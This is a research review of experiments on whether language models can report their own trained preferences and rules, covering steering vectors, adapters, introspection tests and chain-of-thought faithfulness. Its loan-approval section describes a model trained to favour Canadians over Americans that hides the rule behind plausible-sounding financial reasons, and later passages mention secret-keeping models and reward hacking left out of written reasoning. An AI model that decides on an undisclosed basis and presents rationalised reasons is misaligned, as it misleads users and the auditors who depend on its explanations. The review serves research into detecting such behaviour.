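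The swapped vectors also allow a rough estimate of the missing baseline. If an irrelevant vector leaves the answers mostly unchanged, the untrained Qwen model would probably score near .2 on code and .1 on risk. Training would then account for most of the .85 on insecure code. The estimate is rough because an irrelevant vector might change the answers in some other way. It also doesn't cover the word game or apply to the 1.00 on risk in the table, which comes from a different model, Gemma 2 9B.

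### One cause for choices and statements

A vector trained only to change a model's choices also changes the model's statements about itself, so the choices and the statements share a cause. This doesn't establish that the model derives those statements from the process that makes the choices.

If the vector enters at layer 22, the later layers might use it to pick the risky option and, separately, to prefer the word "risk" in an answer. Both outputs would change together without either depending on the other. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes the general problem. When an experimenter changes an internal state and the model correctly reports the new state, the change may have reached the report by a route that bypasses that state. For example, fine-tuning might create a stored self-description alongside the habit, and the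 model would then still call itself risk-seeking even if it stopped preferring risk.

In *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, researchers added the risk vector at each layer in turn to see whether the model's choices and its self-descriptions are produced differently. They measured the self-descriptions with ten questions about the model's own attitude to risk. Roughly the same layers worked for both, though those for the self-descriptions may have been slightly later. The researchers suggest that the model may have no separate mechanism for awareness.

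The layers show where the vector has to enter to have an effect, but two processes that start in the same place can still differ afterwards. A more revealing result from the same report is that the answers changed little when the researchers removed the word "you" from the ten questions, so that they no longer asked about the model. A model describing itself should distinguish "Do you prefer risk?" from a question about whether risk is preferable. Ten questions are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits a general bias towards risk better than a report on the model's own choices.

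A better experiment would leave the vector in place and block its effect on choices further along the network. Suppose the model then chose safely. If it also called itself cautious, its description would depend on something in the choice process, but if it still called itself risk-seeking, the description would have come from a separate process. None of the steering experiments described here includes this step. Some of the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues made changed the model's choices without much effect on its statements.

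### How a constant vector can carry a condition

In one version of the risk test, the model should take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token every time, with or without the trigger, and the model chose correctly on almost all new examples. This is surprising because a rule that applies only in some circumstances should be hard to implement with a constant vector.

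The likely explanation involves attention, which lets one token use information from earlier ones. At each token, the model computes a set of numbers called a query and compares it with another set, called a key, at every earlier token. Where the two match well, the model brings over a third set, called values, from the earlier token. The vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the keys on the trigger, whose values happen to push the model towards risk. If the prompt contains no trigger, the altered query has no keys to match.

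To check this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with those of the original model. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it shows that the constant vector's effect depends on information that attention retrieves from elsewhere in the prompt.

As with an adapter, the model could not report this conditional habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested models whose hidden behaviours also depended on triggers, and most rarely mentioned those behaviours without a reporting adapter. In the one case where Kutsyk and Zieliński tried steering the model during its answers instead of training an adapter, they did not reproduce the adapter's effect.

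They also examined when the information becomes available. They saved a model at five points while it learned to answer in French after a rare trigger string, and trained a new reporting adapter for each saved version. They measured learning as the average score for French in replies with the trigger minus the average without it. While this difference was .26 or less, the model reported correctly on at most 8% of the questions, even with five attempts at each. Once it reached .70, the model reported correctly on more than half. Most of the training was already done by the second point, when the difference was still only .26, so the reports followed what the model had learned to do and not simply how much data it had seen.

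### A hundred characters with five weights each

In the Macbeth experiment, Plunkett and colleagues gave the model five random weights for each of a hundred characters, so it had to use a different set for each one. A constant vector is the same list of numbers whether the prompt is about Macbeth or Jason Bourne, so it cannot by itself determine whose weights apply.

Space isn't the main difficulty. Suppose later layers read the weight of attribute $i$ by multiplying the activations by some direction $r_i$. A vector $v$ would install all 500 target weights if

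$$r_i \cdot v = \omega_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 500$$

With 5,000 dimensions and 500 sufficiently different directions, a suitable $v$ exists. But the original model would already need to have those 500 directions, including one for the hose reach of a vacuum system, and use them for both choices and reports. That is much less plausible than the model already having a concept of risk.

In this experiment, a model could identify the weights from the attributes alone, because only Macbeth chooses between flats. If Banquo also chose between flats and liked high ceilings as much as Macbeth dislikes them, the same $r_i \cdot v$ would have to be both positive and negative, so the model would need to combine the character's name with the attribute. Adding several characters who choose between the same things would therefore make the test harder to pass with a constant vector.

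An adapter doesn't have this limitation, because even at rank 1 it can add a different multiple of $b$ at each token. If $b$ meant "counts in favour", for example, the adapter could add a large negative multiple at Macbeth's ceiling height and a small positive one at his floor area. These additions would all lie on one line and pass the cosine test described above, but replacing them with their average would destroy the rule.

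This distinction also matters for broader claims that steering can replace fine-tuning. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which the two have nearly the same effect. Their steering method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. But what it adds can depend on the activations it receives, so its success is weak evidence about whether a constant vector could store a hundred sets of preferences.

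None of these papers trained a constant vector on the hundred characters, though doing so with an open model would take little compute. If the model with that vector chose correctly for most of the characters, the steering explanation would apply much more widely than it now seems to.

### Where Qwen3 stores the weights

Atkinson and colleagues provide the closest look inside a model that has learned such weights. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose well at checkpoint 1000 but did not report its weights accurately until checkpoint 3000. To find what had changed, they removed the adapter from more and more of the 64 layers, starting from either end, and tracked how the choices and reports deteriorated. At the later checkpoint, the same removals took effect five to six layers earlier. The information about preferences had apparently moved towards the beginning of the network.

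The researchers suggest that the model puts information into words at a certain depth, and can report its preferences only if they are available by then. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preference weights when they trained adapters in all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between its reports and its choices stayed near zero or became negative. Because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences, this is good evidence that location affects the reports.

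It also fits another result, in which the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered, although it had trained without doing so. Its reports were then fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. Written reasoning lets information from the late layers reach the early ones, because each word the model writes passes through the early layers again. The model might write out a few imagined choices for Macbeth and infer his weights from them. That is only one possible explanation of a single training run, and a model that did this would be observing its own choices as an outsider could.

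To compare choices and reports more directly, Atkinson and colleagues froze the model at checkpoints 1000 and 3000 and trained a small rank-2 adapter on top of each for one new character. They repeated this with different characters and kept 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports by turning the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps and tracing the change in the model's predictions back to each part.

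In the accurate adapters, contributions to both the reports and the choices peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, contributions to the reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to the choices peaked at layer 49. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged .34 for the accurate adapters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of .16 to .36 for the difference.

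These estimates are approximate, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept only the adapter matrices that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the adapter on the other task. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the full effect. This is causal evidence that choices and reports rely on the same parts of the accurate adapters.

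An auditor can't yet use this method to decide whether to trust a particular model. The similarity scores have standard deviations of .26 and .10, so the groups overlap. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, a cut-off of .2 would reject about 30% of the accurate adapters and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. Every accurate adapter in the comparison uses the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one uses the earlier checkpoint, so the difference in similarity might come from something else that changed during the 2,000 training steps between the two checkpoints.

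Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing the hundred original characters within checkpoint 1000. Characters with more accurate reports tended to have more similar contributions, but the correlation was only .20, with a 95% interval from .01 to .38. Similarity would then account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and the researchers call the result "a sign of life".

If the result holds up, it would show that the model keeps one store of Macbeth's preferences and uses it both to make choices and to report the preferences. The choices and reports would then share a cause, and the model could report the preferences without observing itself choose. But a shared store would be more useful to an auditor than two separate copies, because later training that changed the stored weights would tend to change the choices and reports together.

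## When choices and stated reasons diverge

In the Macbeth experiment, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. People who use a language model rarely ask this. They read the reasons it gives with its decision, and a model may leave out a factor that it could report if asked. Plunkett and colleagues likewise distinguish their own experiments, which test what influences models can report, from most research on models' written reasoning, which looks at the influences models mention unprompted.

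### A loan officer that doesn't mention nationality

The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* used reinforcement learning to teach a very simple rule to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small chat model, and then checked the model's written reasoning for any sign of the rule. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

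Each prompt described an applicant for a $5,000 loan by age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its analysis, and recommend approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. A reply earned up to 0.5 points for its format, up to 0.5 for giving a valid recommendation, up to 2 for giving the right one, and none for the reasons in its analysis.

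The applicants' finances gave little basis for judging them. The researchers drew each applicant's expenses from a bell curve centred on their income, with a standard deviation of $1,000, so nearly everyone had a surplus or deficit of less than $2,000 a year.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for about 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. After training, 43.9% of its replies mentioned nationality, compared with 42.8% before. The model usually mentioned nationality when summarizing the application and never gave it as a reason.

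The model gave reasons other than nationality. The researchers show its replies about two 65-year-old administrators who differ only in nationality and whose expenses exceed their income by $1,090. The model recommends approval for the Canadian, calling the deficit "not significant enough to be a major concern." It recommends rejection for the American, citing the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and adding that he may soon retire.

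Nationality influenced the recommendations mostly by shaping these analyses. The researchers took 1,200 replies whose analysis didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the prompt, kept the analysis and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Someone reading a single reply would see the reasoning that led to the recommendation, but not what had shaped that reasoning.

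The model could also change its recommendation when it was allowed to write more. When the researchers let it add to the old analysis, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same, and when they kept only the first half of that analysis, about 37% did. One reader of the study argued that the model relies on its analysis only because nothing in training penalises this, and that longer or more varied training would teach it to use the nationality directly. If so, the written reasoning would become even less informative.

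### Other biases and the study's limits

The researchers repeated the experiment with gender, age, education, occupation and net income as the deciding attribute. The model learned every rule except one, approving only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree, which it learned in part. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply mentioned the deciding attribute and whether it gave that attribute as a reason for the decision. The share of replies that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, but the share that gave the deciding attribute as a reason changed only modestly, rising for some rules and falling for others.

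Even these shares overstate how well the model explains its choices. One rule was to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn. The trained model often mentioned net income, and the judge counted this as using the attribute. But the model described surpluses as too small to support a loan and deficits as too small to matter. Each reply looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare many replies to see that the model prefers applicants with a deficit.

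The researchers say the work is incomplete and below publication standard. They tested one model, whose earlier training may have taught it not to cite nationality or gender. They also had trouble defining when a reply uses an attribute as a reason, and their rules were so simple that the model didn't need to reason in writing to follow them.

The researchers never asked the trained model, in a fresh context, which applicants it approves. The study therefore shows that the model didn't volunteer the rule, but not that it couldn't state it.

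### Reinforcement learning and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains the explanation along with the decision. In the loan study, the model wrote eight replies about each applicant, and the training method compared their rewards:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for reply $k$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes every word of a reply more likely if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose five of eight replies about a Canadian recommend approval and three recommend rejection, all in the right format. The approvals earn 3 points each and the rejections 1, so the average is 2.25 and all five approvals become more likely, along with the reasons they contain. An approval that cited the applicant's nationality would be reinforced no more than one that praised his stable job.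 If no reply cites nationality, training cannot reinforce that reason. Once all eight replies are right, their rewards are equal and training stops making any of them more or less likely.

The results for the other rules fit this account. Before training, the researchers measured how often using an attribute as a reason went together with the right answer. After training, the model tended to use a reason more if it had gone with right answers and less if it had conflicted with them.

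Demonstrations can train a model's choices without training its explanations. In the Macbeth experiment, the model learned to write only A or B, so training never rewarded it for giving a reason other than the real one. This is a good argument for expecting less candid explanations after reinforcement learning than after training on demonstrations, but comparing the loan study with the Macbeth experiment can't confirm it. The loan model was much smaller, its rule was socially unacceptable, and nobody asked it for the rule.

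*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* makes a fairer comparison by using both methods on the same task, an invented game in which two players each move one piece around a four-by-four grid. A player wins by capturing the other's piece, but can capture only from squares that form a checkerboard pattern. The researchers trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on demonstrations of the best move. They also trained both models by reinforcement learning, letting them reason in writing before each move.

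Both models learned to play under both training methods, and neither could state the rules in a separate context. After reinforcement learning, Llama gave wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know the game. In Agarwal's recipe experiment, reports also failed after both kinds of training. So the training method alone doesn't explain why the loan model didn't mention nationality.

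One limit of the game study is that its models learned their tasks so narrowly that they often did worse on slight variations, such as inserting a number into an already sorted list. A model trained on more varied versions of the game might have been able to explain it. In another task, the model had to look up two numbers in a table and add them. It often stated this rule correctly after training, but it had guessed the rule about as often before, so its correct answers weren't evidence that training had taught it to state the rule.

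### Preferences that nobody trained in

The models in these experiments had only recently learned their rules. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni study preferences that models already have. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option is rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option is better than the other on at least one attribute.

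They used two versions each of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, one that reasons before answering and one that does not (or, for the GPT models, reasons very little). This gave eight settings. For each setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 of the model's choices and tested it on 1,200 more, made on new problems. The model had to name its choice and then the attribute that mattered most, in a single line, so unlike in the Macbeth experiment, it could see its decision when it gave its reason.

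The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. The attribute the model named matched the main driver of the choice inferred from the regression only 61.0% of the time.

To find the driver, Freedman and Toni multiply the regression's coefficient for each attribute by the difference between the options:

$$C_f = \beta_f\, d_f$$

The coefficient $\beta_f$ measures how strongly attribute $f$ usually affects the choice, and $d_f$ is option A's level of $f$ minus option B's, with low, medium and high counted as −1, 0 and 1. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts. The coefficients and drugs in this example are invented.

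| Attribute | Coefficient | Difference, A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Durability | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.2 |

The total is slightly positive, so the regression predicts A, mainly because of safety. Efficacy usually affects this model's choices more, but here the drugs differ more in safety than in efficacy.

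### How to read the 61%

The score can also count a good reason as wrong. In the example, the total is 0.2, so the regression gives A a probability of only 55%, and the model will often choose B. Efficacy is then the best available reason for its choice, but naming it counts as wrong because the regression predicted A, with safety as the driver.

The regression predicts the wrong option in 19.6% of cases. An attribute that favours one option can't favour the other, so a model that always names a reason for its own choice will miss the driver in all of those cases. It could score only about 80% even if it knew its reasons perfectly. By this estimate, about half of the mismatches, which make up 39% of cases, aren't evidence against the models' reports.

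Guessing can also score higher than the 25% expected from picking one of the four attributes at random. A model could pick at random among only the attributes on which its chosen option is better, and often there are just one or two. By a rough calculation that assumes the three levels are equally common, this would match the driver about half the time. The 61.0% therefore lies between about 50% for a model that gives a merely plausible reason and about 80% for one that gives the true reason.

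Match rates also varied widely around the average. GPT-5-nano without reasoning matched the driver in only 36.8% of choices between pieces of software, while GPT-5-mini with reasoning did so in 85.2% of choices between policies. Both GPT models and Qwen3 matched more often with reasoning in every theme. Ministral's reasoning version, a separately trained model with less predictable choices, matched less often than its version without reasoning.

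Freedman and Toni also asked the models, in a fresh context, to score each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. The attribute with the highest score matched the driver 61.3% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on asking for a single word.

Two control versions of the drug task replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of answers, and the regression identified it as the driver in at most 1.6% of cases. This shows that the models don't name attributes blindly, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone could guess that the border on a drug's label didn't decide the choice.

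### Testing the inferred driver

A regression summarises thousands of choices and can be wrong about any one of them. It uses the same coefficients for every problem and, as in the Macbeth experiment, fits a weighted sum even if the language model chooses in some other way. The language models are also inconsistent. When Freedman and Toni posed the same problem in different layouts and repeated each version, two answers gave the same choice only 73% of the time.

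They tried two alternatives to see how much the form of the regression matters. One lets a difference of two levels count for more or less than twice a difference of one. The other also uses how the model chose when it faced the same combination of differences. In the three main themes, the first agreed with the original on the driver in 96% of cases and the second in 93%, and the models' answers matched the drivers about as often as before. The form of the regression therefore explains little of the mismatch. But all three versions rely on the same choices, so they could share an error.

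Occlusion tests are stronger evidence because they change the model's input by hiding or neutralising part of it. Freedman and Toni either removed an attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options. In the example above, setting safety to medium for both drugs would change the total from 0.2 to −1.6, and the regression would then predict that the model chooses A only 17% of the time. When GPT-5-mini chose between drugs, occluding the attributes with the largest coefficients changed the most choices.

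They looked at 314 cases in which the model had named one attribute and the regression identified another. For this test they took the driver from the option the model had actually chosen, which avoids the problem with wrong predictions.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed after altering the regression's driver | Choice changed after altering the attribute the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
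| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the regression and the model disagreed, the regression was right more often, but it was still often wrong. The attributes the model named may also have influenced its choices somewhat, though models this inconsistent would have changed some of their choices even if those attributes had no influence.

Many of the disagreements concern close calls. The model's answer differed from the regression's 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Part of this drop is expected, because the largest gaps tend to occur when only one attribute favours the chosen option, so the model has only one sensible answer.

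### Why 61% and .54 measure different things

The 61.0% can't be compared with the correlation of .54 for GPT-4o in the Macbeth experiment. The 61.0% is the share of single answers that were right, while the .54 is a correlation over 500 weights. Pure guessing would give a correlation of about zero, whereas a plausible guess at the driver is right about half the time.

Two imaginary models show how far the measures can come apart. Suppose one model knows which attribute has the largest weight for each character, and whether it counts for or against an option, but nothing about the other four. It reports 100 or −100 for that attribute and 0 for the rest. With weights spread evenly from −100 to 100, the largest of five has an average size of 5/6 of the maximum, and the correlation is

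$$r = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}}} \approx .65$$

The other model has information only about the signs of the weights. That is enough for a correlation of .87, but it identifies the most important attribute only by chance, one time in five. The model with the lower correlation identifies it every time, so the two measures would rank the models in opposite orders.

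A driver also applies to a single decision, while a weight applies to all of a character's decisions. Common sense also helps a model explain a preference for safe drugs, but it doesn't help with random weights. Comparing the two results would require scoring both kinds of report on the same model and the same choices.

### Why a report can fail

When a report doesn't match a model's choices, there are several possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

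| Possible cause | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| The model didn't learn the rule | Its choices between new options don't follow the rule |
| It learned the rule but can't put it into words | It follows the rule and can state the same rule from examples in its prompt, but fails in a fresh context however researchers ask |
| It can state the rule, but its training discourages this | It states the rule once researchers counteract the discouragement, while similar models without the rule do not |
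| The estimate of its behaviour is wrong | Changing the attribute that the model named affects its choices more than changing the attribute from the estimate |

A failure to learn is the easiest cause to check, but a good score on new examples doesn't always rule it out, because the model may have learned a narrower rule that gives the same answers on anything resembling its training data. Researchers should therefore also vary the task, for instance by describing Macbeth's flats in sentences instead of lists.

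An inability to put the rule into words is the hardest cause to establish, because another way of asking might always work. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the correlation between models' predictions of a factor's influence and its actual influence from near zero to over .66. When the same models had to explain their decisions, however, they struggled to name the factors they had correctly identified as influential, so a test that used only open explanations would have missed what they could predict.

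Training can also damage a model's general ability to explain things. In the game study, models trained for a long time on chess puzzles tended to answer any question about chess with a move. Researchers can check for this by asking about something the model could explain before training, such as how a knight moves. If it no longer can, they can learn little from its failure to state the learned rule.

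Examining a model's internal states can show that it has learned a rule, but not whether it is unable or unwilling to state that rule. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one model to know the user's gender but keep it secret, then tested techniques that might help another language model guess it, including some that use the first model's internal states.

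To find out whether training has discouraged a model from stating a preference, researchers have to counteract that discouragement. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied models that make statements they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception worked best. If either method led the loan model to admit that it favours Canadians, the model would have been able to state the rule all along. Researchers would need to use the same method on a copy with a different bias, because such training might make a model confess to discrimination in general. Where training has suppressed the words of the answer, as Agarwal suspects in the recipe experiment, researchers could let the model choose from a list of lettered options.

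Several of the researchers who ran the loan study later tried to prevent the problem. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that learn to earn rewards in unintended ways without revealing this in their written reasoning. It proposes fine-tuning a model, before reinforcement learning begins, to acknowledge such influences. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can then strengthen acknowledgements that the model already makes.

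The loan study rules out two of the causes. The model followed the rule almost perfectly, so it had learned it. The estimate of its behaviour is also hard to doubt, because the researchers chose the rule and changing only the nationality could reverse the recommendation. The model was plausibly discouraged from stating the rule, since the prompt asked about repayment and a chat model might well avoid mentioning nationality. But it also seldom cited education or occupation, which are much more acceptable reasons, when those decided the outcome. A first test would be to ask the trained model in a fresh context which applicants it approves, and the researchers have published the code needed to train it again.

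## What an accurate report shows about self-knowledge

Suppose someone asks the loan model in a fresh context which applicants it approves, and it correctly answers "Canadians". An auditor could use that answer regardless of how the model arrived at it. But a correct answer about oneself doesn't require self-knowledge. For example, someone can correctly say he is right-handed by inferring it only from the fact that most people are.

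In the Macbeth experiment, GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at .54 with the weights behind its choices. At least five explanations could account for that.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | The untrained model gives similar answers | Random weights |
| Reading its own earlier answers | Reports are accurate only with those answers in the conversation | A fresh context |
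| Silently simulating choices and inferring the rule | Reports vary with the options that the model has in front of it | Reports that ignore those options |
| Cached self-knowledge, a description stored during training | Reports stay the same when only the choice process changes | Reports that follow such a change |
| Reading the choice process as it runs | Reports change as soon as the choice process does | Reports that don't follow such a change |

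Random weights make general knowledge nearly useless, and the untrained GPT-4o's answers correlated with the learned weights at only .10. Even this small overlap explains very little of the .54. Statisticians can remove the influence of one set of numbers from the correlation between two others, which gives a partial correlation. With the untrained model's answers removed, GPT-4o's correlation would be at least

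$$\sqrt{\frac{.54^2 - .10^2}{1 - .10^2}} \approx .53$$

however closely the trained model's reports resembled them.

The fresh context stops the model from reading its earlier answers if it replies without first reasoning in writing. Neither control affects the other three explanations.

### Silent simulation

A model can also make a choice without writing it down. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) calls this self-simulation. If asked whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number, a model might compute the answer in its earlier layers, then use its later layers to check whether the number is even. In the Macbeth experiment, the model could silently choose between the two flats in the prompt, then credit whatever favours the flat it chose.

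One silent choice reveals little about five weights. But the experimenters averaged ten reports for each character, and each prompt presented a new decision. Suppose the model silently chooses by the right rule and reports each weight in proportion to how much better the chosen option is on that attribute. By a rough calculation that treats the attributes as independent, a single report would correlate with the true weights at

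$$r_1 \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{5\pi}} \approx .36$$

and the average of ten reports would correlate with them at

$$r_{10} \approx \frac{10\,r_1}{\sqrt{10 + 90\,r_1^2}} \approx .77$$

Silent simulation could therefore explain all of GPT-4o's .54, even with many mistakes.

The ten separate reports could test whether GPT-4o infers its weights by simulating a choice between the two flats in the prompt. If it does, it would report a more positive weight for ceiling height when the flat it would choose has the higher ceiling, and a more negative weight when that flat has the lower one. If its answers don't vary in this way, it isn't inferring its weights from that pair. Another check would be to leave the pair out of the prompt, although the model might then imagine one.

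Binder and colleagues have some indirect evidence for simulation. Their models learned to predict features of short answers, such as the second character. But the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. This pattern fits simulation, because a model can silently compute a word but probably not a whole story.

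### Cached self-knowledge and reading the choice process

Training a model to turn down flats with high ceilings for Macbeth may also teach it a description, that he dislikes high ceilings. When someone asks about his preferences, the model would repeat that description without using whatever makes it turn the flats down. This cached self-knowledge would be accurate because the same training produced both the description and the refusals.

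Or the model may compare the flats in the prompt, detect how strongly ceiling height affects the comparison, and express that as a number. The process it uses to choose between flats would then cause the report.

Plunkett and colleagues say they "did not test whether the models are introspecting", so they can't tell which of these two explanations is right. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* quotes Betley and colleagues, who say it is unclear whether reports match internal states because of a direct causal link or a common cause.

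Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, show on a small scale how a model might acquire cached self-knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its reply with a random word from a list of 50, or to use one as the second word. The model then became better at answering what its first or second word would be, though it had never seen such a question in training. General knowledge can't help with random words, so it must have learned the answers from the training.

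However, the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 words. A model that ignored the question about itself and answered the original prompt would also name its first word correctly. The experiment shows that training on answers can improve a model's reports about those answers, but not that the model stored a separate description of them.

### The character objection

GPT-4o chose flats in the role of Macbeth, so its reports may describe a character, much as someone who has read *Hamlet* can describe Hamlet. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares this to a fictional diary. The character isn't introspecting, even if the entries are searching, and the diary doesn't reveal what went on in the author's mind. A language model could likewise play an introspective character without itself introspecting.

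Plunkett and colleagues have since run similar experiments without characters, instructing the model to make its own choices, and they report similar results. This is a good reply to the worry that the models could report preferences only for a fictional person. It doesn't answer Zakharova, because she thinks a chatbot's "I" may be another role.

For an auditor, it matters more whether the model's reports depend on its having made choices at all. It could have learned Macbeth's tastes as a fact about the world, as GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 is Paris. To test this, researchers could train a model on documents that record which flats Banquo bought, without having it choose for him, and then ask for his weights. If it reported Banquo's weights as accurately as Macbeth's, then practice in choosing would not have made its reports more accurate.

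### Comparing the model with an observer

Psychologists faced a similar problem when studying people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misjudged what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen based on the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

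In another experiment, people learned lists of words, some of which made certain answers to later questions more likely. Participants and outsiders both guessed which words had affected the participants' answers. The outsiders' guesses did not correlate with the real effects but closely matched the participants' guesses. Both groups apparently relied on the same ideas about what influences people.

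Comparing the model with an outside observer also helps to interpret accurate reports, because a model that does no better than the observer may have used only information the observer had. The absolute scores still matter, because the two can tie whether both are accurate or both are inaccurate.

Binder and colleagues used other language models as the outsiders. They asked a model how it would answer a prompt, for example what the second character of its answer would be or whether it would choose the option that makes more money, and did not let it reason in writing. They then ran the prompt separately to see what it did. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of questions about that model. They tested the models on questions from six datasets left out of training.

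After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4% versus 36.6%). More training data would probably not have closed the gap, since in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

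The models could also estimate, to some extent, how likely their different answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is well calibrated, it will predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". Although training had included only the most likely answers, Llama's average error in such probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

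This is the best evidence so far that a language model can know something about itself that a well-trained observer doesn't, but it concerns only the content of single short answers. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, the observer, did at least as well, at 76.5%. An auditor would be more interested in a tendency like this than in the second character of an answer.

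### Observers that resemble the model

The observers in that experiment may also have been too different from the models they predicted. A Llama model could predict its own answers by assuming that other models answer as it does, but this assumption would work less well for an observer with different training data and design. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models still predict themselves better than other models do after accounting for similarity.

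They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking questions such as which was the better English sentence. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they correlated A's answers with B's probabilities. In simplified form, their analysis was

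$$r(\text{answers}_A, \text{probabilities}_B) = a + b \cdot \text{similarity}(A,B) + c \cdot [A = B]$$

where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. A model with special access to its own preferences would make $c$ positive.

The researchers found no such effect. Some of their models differed only in their random starting point, and a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a model that differed only in this way. The researchers got the same result when they asked models which of two words better continues a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation.

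Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. Their correlations for grammar never exceeded .25, which left little room for an advantage to show. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves. The two studies are compatible because training may create an ability that models otherwise lack, or similarity may explain part of the advantage that Binder and colleagues found.

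Naphade and colleagues did find an advantage without such training. On tasks such as predicting a particular word of a model's output, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). But the comparison did not control for similarity between models, so the same objection applies.

### An observer with the training data

In the Macbeth experiment, an observer could do very well with a plain logistic regression on the demonstrations. Because the demonstrations contain no mistakes, this regression should recover the target weights at least as well as the experimenters' regression did from GPT-4o-mini's choices, where the correlation was .87. If its errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's, its estimates would correlate with GPT-4o's learned weights at .87 × .84, or .73.

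GPT-4o's reports of its own preferences reached .54 before it practiced reporting them and .74 afterward. So someone with the training data could probably have described those preferences better than GPT-4o did before the practice, and about as well as it did afterward.

Binder and colleagues define a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. The demonstrations imply Macbeth's target weights, so a stronger model trained on them could report the weights too. The Macbeth experiment therefore can't show introspection in this sense, even if GPT-4o does base its reports on its choice process. Those reports could still help an auditor who doesn't have the training data.

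### Knowledge of the rule or of the model

The regression would miss cases where GPT-4o departs from the rule in its training data. These cases let us distinguish knowledge about the data from knowledge about the model itself.

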